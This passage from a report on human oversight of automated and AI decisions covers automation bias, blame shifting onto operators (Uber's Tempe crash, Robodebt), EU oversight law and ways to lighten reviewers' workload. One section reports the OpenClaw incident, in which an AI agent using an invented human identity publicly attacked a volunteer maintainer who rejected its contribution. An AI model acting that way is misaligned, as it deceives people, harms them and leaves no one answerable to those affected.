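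De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for thousands of calls and compared them with screeners' decisions. When screeners saw a middling score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of families for investigation if the correct score was higher, and around 30% otherwise. Investigators later offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the first group, but to only 15% in the second, so the screeners had probably noticed real problems.

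Screeners were also less likely to follow scores that were wrongly high. They needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating a family labeled highest-risk. They investigated 66% of all families with that label, but 57% of those who had received it by mistake. This difference is smaller, and for lower scores there was no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates. Staff seem to have been better at noticing danger the tool had missed than at correcting its overestimates.

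De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Screeners heard the caller's account and had both the access and the time to read the family's records, which still showed the correct history. They had made these decisions for years without a score, so they knew what to look for. The tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may have encouraged screeners to look at the records themselves.

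The study can't separate these reasons because it examined past decisions without varying the conditions. The recalculated score is also only the tool's estimate and may be wrong about a family. Many of the mistakes were small.

Some of this protection would probably survive a heavier workload. Screeners would still have to take the call, so they would hear information the tool didn't have. But reading the records is optional and slow, so it would be one of the first tasks they dropped. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research that found more overreliance under time pressure. They also ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived, who would never have worked without it, would do as well. The benefits reviewers are in a weaker position than the hotline staff in both respects, because they usually haven't spoken to the claimant and new ones get little practice on ordinary claims.

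### How staff adjust their trust after errors

People who see an algorithm make mistakes often stop relying on it, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. In the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make the same mistake repeatedly, and were more willing to use it when they had some control over its output.

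Ideally, staff would lower their trust only for the kind of case the system gets wrong. A caseworker who corrects the custody error every morning should distrust the system on custody claims and no others. A caseworker who also rechecks every income figure adds to the review load and catches few additional errors. Staff need feedback, such as the results of appeals, to learn where the system fails, but an overloaded office has little time to collect it.

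Too little trust can waste a good system. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and others of several hundred radiologists. The AI tool was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, yet those who used it did no better on average than those who didn't. They gave its predictions too little weight. They also forgot that the tool used much of the same information they did, so they counted some evidence twice.

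Distrusting a system does not necessarily protect people from following its bad advice. Trusting a system and acting on its advice are different things, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. A reviewer who no longer believes the system may still approve its recommendations because nobody has the 15 minutes it takes to check them. An employer who asks staff whether they trust the system would therefore learn little about how carefully they check it.

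### Colleagues who pass on poor AI work

When the unchecked work comes from a colleague, people lose trust in the colleague as well as the tool. In September 2025, BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) gives the results of their survey of 1,150 full-time workers in the United States.

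In the previous month, 41% of respondents had received workslop, and dealing with each incident took an average of one hour and 56 minutes. Of those recipients, 53% were annoyed and 42% considered the sender less trustworthy. About half thought the sender less creative, capable or reliable than before, and a third were less likely to want to work with that person again.

Lost trust could add to the load later. A manager who trusts a colleague may read only the summary of a report, but once that trust is gone, the manager checks the figures too, even in reports the colleague wrote with care. The survey didn't measure this extra checking.

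The survey probably overstates how much AI is to blame. Its definition of workslop covers only bad work, which unsurprisingly annoyed recipients, and they might have thought just as badly of someone who sent careless work written without AI. Respondents also had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and estimate how much time they lost. The Next Web puts the cost at $186 per worker per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 41% who received workslop. Applying it to all 10,000 workers would give about $22 million a year.

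Overload may help explain why many AI users in Hinds and colleagues' survey delivered work they hadn't fully checked. A sender who is short of time can leave the checking to the recipient.

### Whether human review makes the public trust a decision

Colleagues can inspect the work they receive, but a claimant usually sees only the decision and perhaps a statement that a member of staff reviewed it.

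In a 2022 survey experiment, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked people to judge the legitimacy of algorithmic decisions about public matters such as parole or health care. People considered the decisions more legitimate when a human helped oversee the algorithm, even if the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. The effect was largest for the most important decisions. The study measured reactions to short descriptions, so people who have lost a benefit may feel differently. It also didn't test how people react when they learn that the human review was very brief, such as ten seconds.

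The legal scholar Ben Green argued in the same year that requiring human oversight can therefore do harm. If reviewers can't reliably correct a government algorithm, their presence makes it look safer than it is, and an agency may adopt a tool that the public would otherwise have rejected. Waldman and Martin's results support his point about appearances. It is harder to establish whether agencies choose worse tools because a person will review the output.

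Reviewers may not realise how little they contributed to a decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The researchers randomly set which of two defensible options the agent would favour for each of four analytical choices and for the final recommendation. The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

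Both options were reasonable, so the specialists weren't making mistakes, and some may have been persuaded by good arguments. But someone reading their explanations would have concluded that an expert had weighed the question independently.

Trust that depends on a nominal review can disappear once people find out how decisions are made. The German bank's customers began to doubt their consultants when the reasons they heard didn't match what they knew about their own finances. The benefits office can truthfully tell claimants that a caseworker reviewed their claim whether the review took 15 minutes or one click. But a claimant who appeals and finds that nobody opened the attached documents has good reason to doubt the office's next letter.

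## Who answers for the decision

If a claimant wins an appeal, the benefits office has to explain why it refused the claim. The file includes the name of the caseworker who approved the AI system's recommendation, but not the names of the developers who left out a rule or the manager who decided how many claims two people should review in a day. The caseworker may therefore have to answer for the refusal even though other people had more control over it.

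### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident, even if nobody intends this.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level the operators needed to know, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Managers had also known about a recurring blockage for weeks but kept the plant running.

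Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission investigating it described systemic problems, but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish points out that "human error" in such accounts usually means the operators' errors, although errors by designers and managers are human errors too.

Her other main case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and one of them raised the nose until the wings lost lift. Lowering the nose would have saved the aircraft. But the two pilots' control sticks moved independently, so neither could feel what the other was doing. The nose also rose so far that the computer rejected the readings and silenced the stall warning.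 When a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, which could make the correct action seem like a mistake. Airbus knew that the sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage focused on the pilots.

Elish traces some of this to rules written long before the crash. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the computers do. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot is left to blame.

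### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, but video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact. The day after the crash, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

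The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Its software kept changing its classification of her and did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It also kept that software from braking hard in an emergency, because false alarms would have made the car brake erratically. Uber relied on Vasquez to brake instead, but the car gave her no useful warning. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

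In its final report in November 2019, the NTSB said the immediate cause was that Vasquez was looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks and supervising its operators poorly, and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a car drive itself.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

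Elish wrote before most of this happened, and the outcome largely bears out her prediction. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because her phone had been streaming a television programme and watching the road was her main job. But Uber gave one person a task that Bainbridge had shown people do badly, then removed both the colleague and the brakes that might have made up for a lapse. Vasquez was a crumple zone in Elish's sense because so little of the criminal liability reached anyone else.

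### When blame reaches the nearest person

Operators do not always take the blame, and Elish gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, a software fault made the machine deliver radiation while displaying an error, so they repeated the dose. The technicians could have learned of the fault only from patients who felt pain. Patients sued the manufacturer, and The New York Times reported a "computer mistake". By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced them to the machine.

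Comparing these cases suggests that blame is more likely to move to the nearest person under four conditions:

- The accident is public, and people want an explanation before investigators have one.
- The person visibly did something wrong, or failed to do something that looks easy afterwards.
- The technology worked as designed, so there is no recognised malfunction to blame.
- A rule or job description already makes that person responsible.

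Blame is less likely to shift to the operator if they had no sign of trouble, if a product defect is obvious, or if an inquiry reports before the public has made up its mind. These are only tendencies. On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, an altimeter had clearly failed, but the official explanation still included the crew's failure to monitor their speed. Elish also chose her cases to illustrate an idea and relied partly on newspaper headlines, so her cases can't show how often operators take the blame.

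Canadian HR Reporter's *'It was the AI, not me'* (2026) describes an IBM survey in which 43% of 8,800 employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer quoted in the article, warns against assuming that everyone who feels blamed was disciplined unfairly. She would treat AI like any other work tool. She considers discipline fair if an employee knew the policy, had training and still sent a client an unchecked error, but sees the case differently if the employee followed the policy, used judgement and checked the output, and a mistake still got through.

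Lapointe's questions are a sensible test, but they should be joined by another about whether the employee had time to check. If the benefits system flags 120 claims a day, the two reviewers can't check them all properly. Someone will break the review policy every day, and when a skipped check turns out to matter, Lapointe's questions alone would count against the caseworker.

### Robodebt

Vasquez had the authority to stop the car but failed to use it. Many staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, could see what was wrong but had no power to correct it.

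Robodebt was a government programme that ran in various forms from 2015 to 2019 and tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It used automated, rule-based calculation and no machine learning. A computer took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by the 26 fortnights in a year, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

The average is right only for people who earn the same amount all year. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses their job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The calculation assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. They therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits, and the government sends them a bill.

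Compliance officers previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. This allowed the government to increase reviews from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

People inside the government objected early and repeatedly. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that calculating debts from averaged income was unlawful. In January 2017, an anonymous compliance officer told The Guardian that managers had instructed staff not to correct mistakes they could see in debt notices. Another officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the Department of Human Services that year to warn that the scheme was charging people money they did not owe. Her warning reached senior officials, but the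 averaging continued. Members of an appeals tribunal also ruled against the method. The department did not appeal, so the rulings affected only the people who brought those cases.

The government gave up the method in November 2019, when it conceded a court case. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, and that Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding about him. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department, had breached the public service's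 code of conduct.

Robodebt's fault lay in a rule that only senior people could withdraw, so a correct explanation of the output would have changed nothing. Nobody can blame the failure on an opaque system, because anyone with a calculator could check a debt, and staff did. Compliance officers could at best repair individual cases, and they also had to deal with the people who received the bills.

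Blame eventually reached senior officials, but only after a court case and a long inquiry, as it did with the Therac-25. Until then it fell mostly on welfare recipients, who were presumed to have misreported their income. Elish describes a milder example from Google's tests of self-driving cars. Google attributed almost all the accidents to human drivers, but a surprising number were rear-end collisions, and the cars may have been driving in ways that the drivers behind them did not expect. Members of the public can therefore take the blame as easily as staff.

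### How people assign blame

Unlike real accidents, experiments can vary one detail of a case and keep the rest the same. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked 1,334 American adults to imagine being jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, others that an AI tool had also missed the problem, and others that the tool had detected it.

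In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when there was no AI, compared with 73% when the tool had detected the bleed. In the lung cancer case, the share rose from 65% to 79%. When the tool had also missed the problem, participants were about as harsh as they were without AI, so the tool's miss gave the radiologist no reliable protection.

When participants learned that half of the tool's alarms were false, the share who sided against the radiologist over the brain bleed fell from 73% to 49%. Many had apparently assumed that a sensible doctor would follow the alarm. The effect was much smaller for lung cancer. Employers could therefore help to defend staff who disagree with an AI system by recording how often the system is wrong.

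In another experiment, managers shifted blame away from people. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, report this study by the consultancy BCG of more than 1,200 managers. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* that the participants worked in human resources and finance, and that all assessed the same document, which contained several errors. The researchers attributed the document to a human employee, an AI tool or a named AI "employee".

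Describing the AI as an employee led managers to find 18% fewer errors. They assigned 9 percentage points less accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. They were also more likely to ask a colleague to review the document, which passes the checking to someone else. This matters outside the laboratory because nearly a third of managers surveyed said their organisations present AI as a teammate or employee, and more than 20% said AI agents appear on the organisation chart.

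A third study, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026), reports a survey of 514 American workers in fields such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. TRADESAFE, which sells safety equipment, ran the survey. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake and led to a serious injury. When AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56% blamed company leaders or the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who handled the document.

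The share blaming leaders or the safety department was 39% when someone had reviewed the AI draft, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure. Some of the blame may have moved to the reviewer. If so, adding a review step shielded the company's leaders from some of their workers' blame, even though the review had failed to catch the mistake.

The respondents and questions differed between studies, which may explain why the results look contradictory. Bernstein's jurors had to decide whether one radiologist had met a duty of care, and could not blame the hospital or the developer. TRADESAFE's respondents could choose between several parties. The managers in BCG's experiment judged a document they had just reviewed, so they had a reason to place responsibility elsewhere. Many of the workers in the survey could picture themselves as the employee in the story, which would make them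 more sympathetic.

The cases also differed in what the person could have done. A radiologist who ignores a correct alarm is on record as having had the answer on the screen, while an employee who handles a procedure that nobody arranged to review has not ignored any warning. This fits Elish's cases, in which operators took the blame when they had, or seemed to have, a chance to prevent the accident. An AI system that raises many alarms records many such chances, including those that staff had no time to act on.

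Together, these results suggest that a manager who regards an AI agent as a colleague may feel less responsible for its work and check it less carefully, while a court or an employer may still hold the manager responsible. Matthew Kropp of BCG told Fortune that an AI can't be fired and has no performance reviews, so a person has to be responsible for the process. However, all three studies used hypothetical cases with nothing at stake, and real jurors hear from lawyers and expert witnesses before they decide.

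### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

Many governments have responded to such problems by requiring a person to oversee the system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 of these policies. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a computer, some require that staff be allowed to depart from the system's advice, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

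Most of the research suggests that people can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, but human oversight policies assume that they can. A reviewer can therefore make an agency's dubious algorithm look safe, and when it causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it. The benefits office would have to test whether two caseworkers with six minutes per claim find the system's errors.

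The evidence that reviewers miss mistakes is strong but not uniform, since staff at the Allegheny County hotline did notice many wrong scores.

The main reply is that people harmed by a decision need someone who can put it right. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition of accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain its conduct, another can question and judge it, and the first may face consequences. An AI system can't take part in this relationship, because nobody can sue it or punish it. If no person or organisation takes its place, the harmed party has nobody to question.

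Nguyen and colleagues describe an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. After a volunteer software maintainer rejected an agent's contribution, the agent publicly attacked the volunteer. It had been using an invented human identity, and no one could identify its operator. Drawing on 15 earlier papers and 27 interviews with experts, Nguyen and colleagues listed 20 conditions that make accountability impossible, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw. They argue that no amount of effort will produce accountability in such a case unless someone changes the arrangement itself. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, because here there is no one to hold responsible.

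SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a September 2026 expert panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG. The panel considered the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 experts who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that describing agents as decision makers helps companies and states "launder responsibility".

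Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management opposed treating them that way for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine for others. The survey had only 29 respondents, so the 72% represents 21 people. Their opinions are informed, but they are limited evidence of how often such governance fails.

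The article about the panel recommends naming a person accountable for every decision and sharing responsibility among the developers, the organisation that uses the agent, and the people who decided what it would do. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations are in tension, because a name is much easier to produce than a system of shared responsibility, and a court or newspaper will look for the name. The same weakness appears in Lee and colleagues' "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which staff answer for decisions they don't control.

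Green's argument and the reply to it are compatible. Green asks whether an agency should adopt a system, and a promise of human review is poor evidence that it should. The reply concerns redress after the system has made a mistake. In Robodebt, for example, putting an officer's name on every debt notice would not have made income averaging lawful, and it might have made the scheme look more respectable. But recipients would have been much better off if they could have reached an officer with the power to cancel a debt.

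Naming someone as responsible for a decision is useful only if that person can change it, has the information and time to do so, and can refer a recurring fault to someone who must respond. The organisation should remain responsible for the rule. In the benefits office, a caseworker could answer for whether a claimant's documents were read, and a named manager for the custody error and the number of claims each reviewer receives.

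### What the law requires of employers

The European Union's AI Act divides these duties between the companies that develop high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. A system that helps a public authority decide who is eligible for benefits counts as high-risk, as do many systems for recruiting and managing staff.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. A screen with no way to correct a wrong recommendation would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

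Article 26 applies to employers and other organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which may add to the workload. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. If an employer breaks these rules, the organisation, not the overseer, pays the fine, which can be as high as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

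Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed amendments that year to delay them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including benefits and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval.

The Act leaves important gaps for overseers. Article 26 requires "support" but doesn't say how many cases one person may review. It gives overseers authority to override, but no specific protection if a manager punishes them for using it. Whistleblower rules protect people who report a breach of the Act, but routinely rejecting a recommendation isn't reporting a breach. The Act's definition of AI also isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a European system like Robodebt would probably fall outside it.

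The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, does more for overseers but covers far fewer of them. It applies only to companies that organise work through apps or websites, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms. It covers automated decisions of any kind, whether made by a simple fixed rule or by machine learning.

Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions effectively. Those people need the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Only a person may suspend or close a worker's account. At least every two years, the company must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, with workers' representatives taking part. If it finds that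 decisions have infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent this from happening again, which can mean changing or abandoning the system. Under Article 11, workers can also demand an explanation and speak to a contact person with the authority to deal with the matter.

This combination comes closer than the AI Act to providing what Robodebt's compliance officers lacked. An overseer can correct an individual decision without fear of punishment, and the company has to deal with the cause. However, the protection covers only people a platform has assigned to oversight. Nurses, bank staff and benefits caseworkers would need similar rules.

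A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline to pass them. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so, with about half of the other 24 countries still debating legislation. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, put the final number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, lists with the other three. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". Until the remaining 23 countries pass these laws, an overseer at a private delivery company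 there generally can't rely on Article 10 against the employer and has only whatever protection national law already provides.

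## How to reduce the load on the people who oversee

Laws that require human oversight don't explain how to make the work manageable. An employer can change the AI system, the flow of cases to reviewers, the reviewers' job, or the way the organisation deals with the faults reviewers find. Most of the remedies below are still designs, mathematical models or simulations, so an employer who adopts one will have to do some of the testing.

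### Outputs that are easier to check and correct

Reviewers could spend their time better if each output came with a reliable estimate of how likely it was to be wrong. Participants in the 2025 workshops on AI grading asked for this, and one said they would "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". Faas and colleagues, who ran the workshops, suggest averaging the estimates for each type of exercise, which may show the system's strengths and weaknesses better than a separate estimate for every answer.

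Such estimates can be badly wrong. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. On mathematics problems, a higher score generally meant a better chance of being right. On medical exam questions, scores below 100% were almost uninformative, and even when all 20 answers agreed, the better model was right only 79% of the time. Larger models may do better, but an office should test the scores on its own cases first. If deciding a claim carefully by hand takes 20 minutes, a test on 300 claims would take 100 hours.

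Staff also need reasons they can pass on to the person affected. For the claimant with $14,000 in savings, a useful reason would include the $10,000 limit, the bank statement the figure came from, and any exceptions the system had not considered, and the claimant might then mention the injury compensation. This is mostly a proposal, although the recruiters at the consumer goods firm did something similar with their redesigned report, which took four months. Developers can supply accurate reasons fairly easily when a system applies written rules. But a language model may produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result, which is no better than the reasons the German loan consultants invented.

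A built-in correction feature would let a caseworker change a wrong fact, note the source of the right one and run the recommendation again. Building it takes developers' time, and some staff might alter facts to get the result they want, so the original value has to stay visible. Correcting one case also doesn't prevent the same error in the next. That requires fixing the cause, as Duke did when it decided to drop unnecessary Sepsis Watch calls.

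### Sending fewer cases to reviewers

Under risk-based sampling, reviewers check the riskiest outputs and a random sample of the rest. The benefits office already reviews the 80 claims its system flags. If it also reviewed 16 of the 320 unflagged claims each day, chosen at random, the extra work would take 96 minutes a day. With 2 errors among the 320, the reviewers would find one about every ten working days. That is few errors for the time spent, but without a sample the office would not know if errors were becoming more common among the unflagged claims.

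Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to work out which outputs a reviewer should check. In their model, checking is worthwhile if the estimated chance of an error is above

θ ÷ (κK)

where θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk of error, and K is the loss if an error gets through. Time costs more when other work is waiting, so a busy reviewer sensibly checks less. In one of their calculations, risky outputs became more common, the queue grew, and the threshold rose from 11% to 33%. The reviewer therefore let more doubtful outputs through just when there were more of them. An office could fix the threshold in advance, but would then need extra staff at busy times. The model has not been through a workplace trial.

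An employer can also limit how much work each reviewer receives. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have very serious consequences, would cap reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week, and provide a separate path for the excess. A cap on time suits the benefits office better than a cap on cases, because a claim can take 6 minutes or 15. On a day with 120 flagged claims, the two reviewers would stop after 720 minutes, leaving 270 minutes of work. A manager would have to decide whether the remaining claims should wait, go to other caseworkers or go through unreviewed. The cap doesn't reduce the total work, but it stops reviewers from skimming claims to get through the excess. The separate path needs enough capacity, or a second queue will form there.

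### Routing cases to the right reviewer

Routing software decides which cases go to a person and which person gets them. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method called DeCCaF that respects each reviewer's capacity. It works as follows:

1. A model learns from past cases how likely the AI system is to be right about a new one.
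2. A second model learns from past decisions how likely each reviewer is to be right about it. Each past case needs a decision from only one reviewer.
3. Both models give more weight to cases where a mistake would cost more.
4. A manager sets the number of cases each reviewer can take in a period, such as a day.
5. An optimisation program looks for the set of assignments with the best chance of correct decisions overall, within those limits.

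The last step can assign someone the type of claim they are worse at. Suppose Ana is right about 95% of custody claims and 90% of savings claims, while Ben is right about 90% and 60%, and each can take only one claim. If Ana takes the custody claim and Ben the savings claim, they will get 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 claims right on average. If they swap, the average rises to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, because Ana is only slightly better than Ben at custody claims but much better at savings claims.

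Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated bank account applications, with nine simulated fraud analysts and an AI classifier. They report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. Their results imply reductions of between 1% and 19% across six scenarios compared with assigning cases at random, though the smallest reduction could not be distinguished from chance.

Unlike simulated analysts, real ones might get tired. They might also resent their assignments, since the software could send the hardest cases to the best people and make their results look worse than their colleagues'. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some random cases so that managers can compare them fairly. The method also limits how many cases people receive, but not how long those cases take. A benefits reviewer who received 40 of the 15-minute claims would need 600 minutes but has only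 360.

Gathering the data could take a lot of time and work as well. The simulation used about 2,900 past decisions for each analyst. A benefits reviewer who handles 40 claims a day would take nearly 15 weeks to make that many, and the office would also need to find out which were correct.

Newer methods learn while they operate. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, estimate how accurate each person or AI system would be on a task, then lower the estimate for any that have already received more than their share. This did better than random assignment in offline tests, one of which used real people's recorded answers. Saketos and colleagues' method sends experts fewer questions as the queue grows. They tested it in simulations that assumed the experts were always right.

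A queue-aware rule would be hard to defend in the benefits office because it could treat two claimants with the same risk of error differently if one applied on a busy day. An overloaded reviewer also treats claimants unequally, but with this rule the office would be adopting unequal treatment as policy.

### Automating some of the checks

Software can also take over part of a review. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a mathematical model of academic journals, assumes that AI screens out some marginal papers and handles routine checks, so people need less time for each remaining paper, though human review is still the bottleneck.

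In the benefits office, a program could show the reviewer the policy exceptions relevant to each claim. If this cut the 20 slowest reviews from 15 minutes to 10, the daily work would fall from 660 minutes to 560, and occupancy from 92% to 78%. Because the office is close to its limit, the average time to complete a claim would fall much more sharply, from 99 minutes to about 32 by the queueing formula.

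Automated checks work best for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a document is missing or a total is correct. They are weaker when they rely on the same information as the system they check. If both use the same outdated bank records, for example, the check will approve the system's mistaken refusal. Reviewers may also stop looking at anything the check has passed. Someone therefore has to test the checks regularly, which uses some of the time they save.

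### Designing a better reviewing job

The 12 participants in the 2025 workshops tried to check an AI system's grades, then designed interfaces on paper. Faas and colleagues compared the designs with SMART, a model of good work from organisational psychology. According to SMART, work should be stimulating, give people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connect them with others and make tolerable demands.

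Two groups left the button for accepting each grade out of their designs, so that reviewers wouldn't feel they had to regrade every answer. Other designs put borderline cases together, reminded reviewers to take a break, or let them post odd answers on a "Board of Shame". Nobody used any of these designs for real work. Leaving out the accept button might suit grading, but in a benefits office the file would no longer show whether anyone had read a claim before refusing it.

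Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, tried similar ideas in a real job. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students used an AI learning assistant, and each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. In week 9 they made six changes:

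- Tutors could filter conversations, for example by length, and choose which to read.
- They could save a conversation for later.
- They received comments on the feedback they had written.
- They could share conversations with other tutors on a discussion page.
- They could send a message to the student.
- The researchers revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback. The new instructions called for shorter explanations and hints that gave less away.

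Tutors liked the filter because they could concentrate on more interesting conversations, and one said the discussion page created "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. However, seven rated the task the same or lower for sociability. The researchers suggest that sharing conversations may have made tutors notice how little contact the task offered.

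The workload was manageable, but the work was still repetitive, and one tutor called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Tutors still didn't know whether their feedback mattered. It changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer had wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it affect students. Tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. The researchers argue that a better interface can't solve this, because someone in charge has to set the standard.

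This is the best workplace evidence for any of the remedies here, but limited. Eight people used the new interface for about three weeks, with no comparison group, and the researchers introduced all six changes together. They measured how the work felt, not whether tutors found more of the assistant's mistakes. The filter could even cause tutors to miss more of them, since the dullest conversations may contain serious errors. An employer who offers such a filter should also assign some cases at random. The changes also take development time, and someone has to write the comments on tutors' feedback.

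### Rotation, practice and staffing

Rotation limits how long anyone reviews at a stretch. Under European Union aviation security rules, staff who screen cabin baggage should normally stop after 20 minutes when images arrive without a break, and do something else for at least 10. Screening baggage is a different job, so this doesn't show that rotation would help people who check AI outputs. If all ten caseworkers in the benefits office shared the 660 minutes of reviewing, each would do 66 minutes a day, instead of two people doing five and a half hours each. But the office would have to train all ten, and each would see only eight flagged claims a day, so they might take longer to notice a recurring fault.

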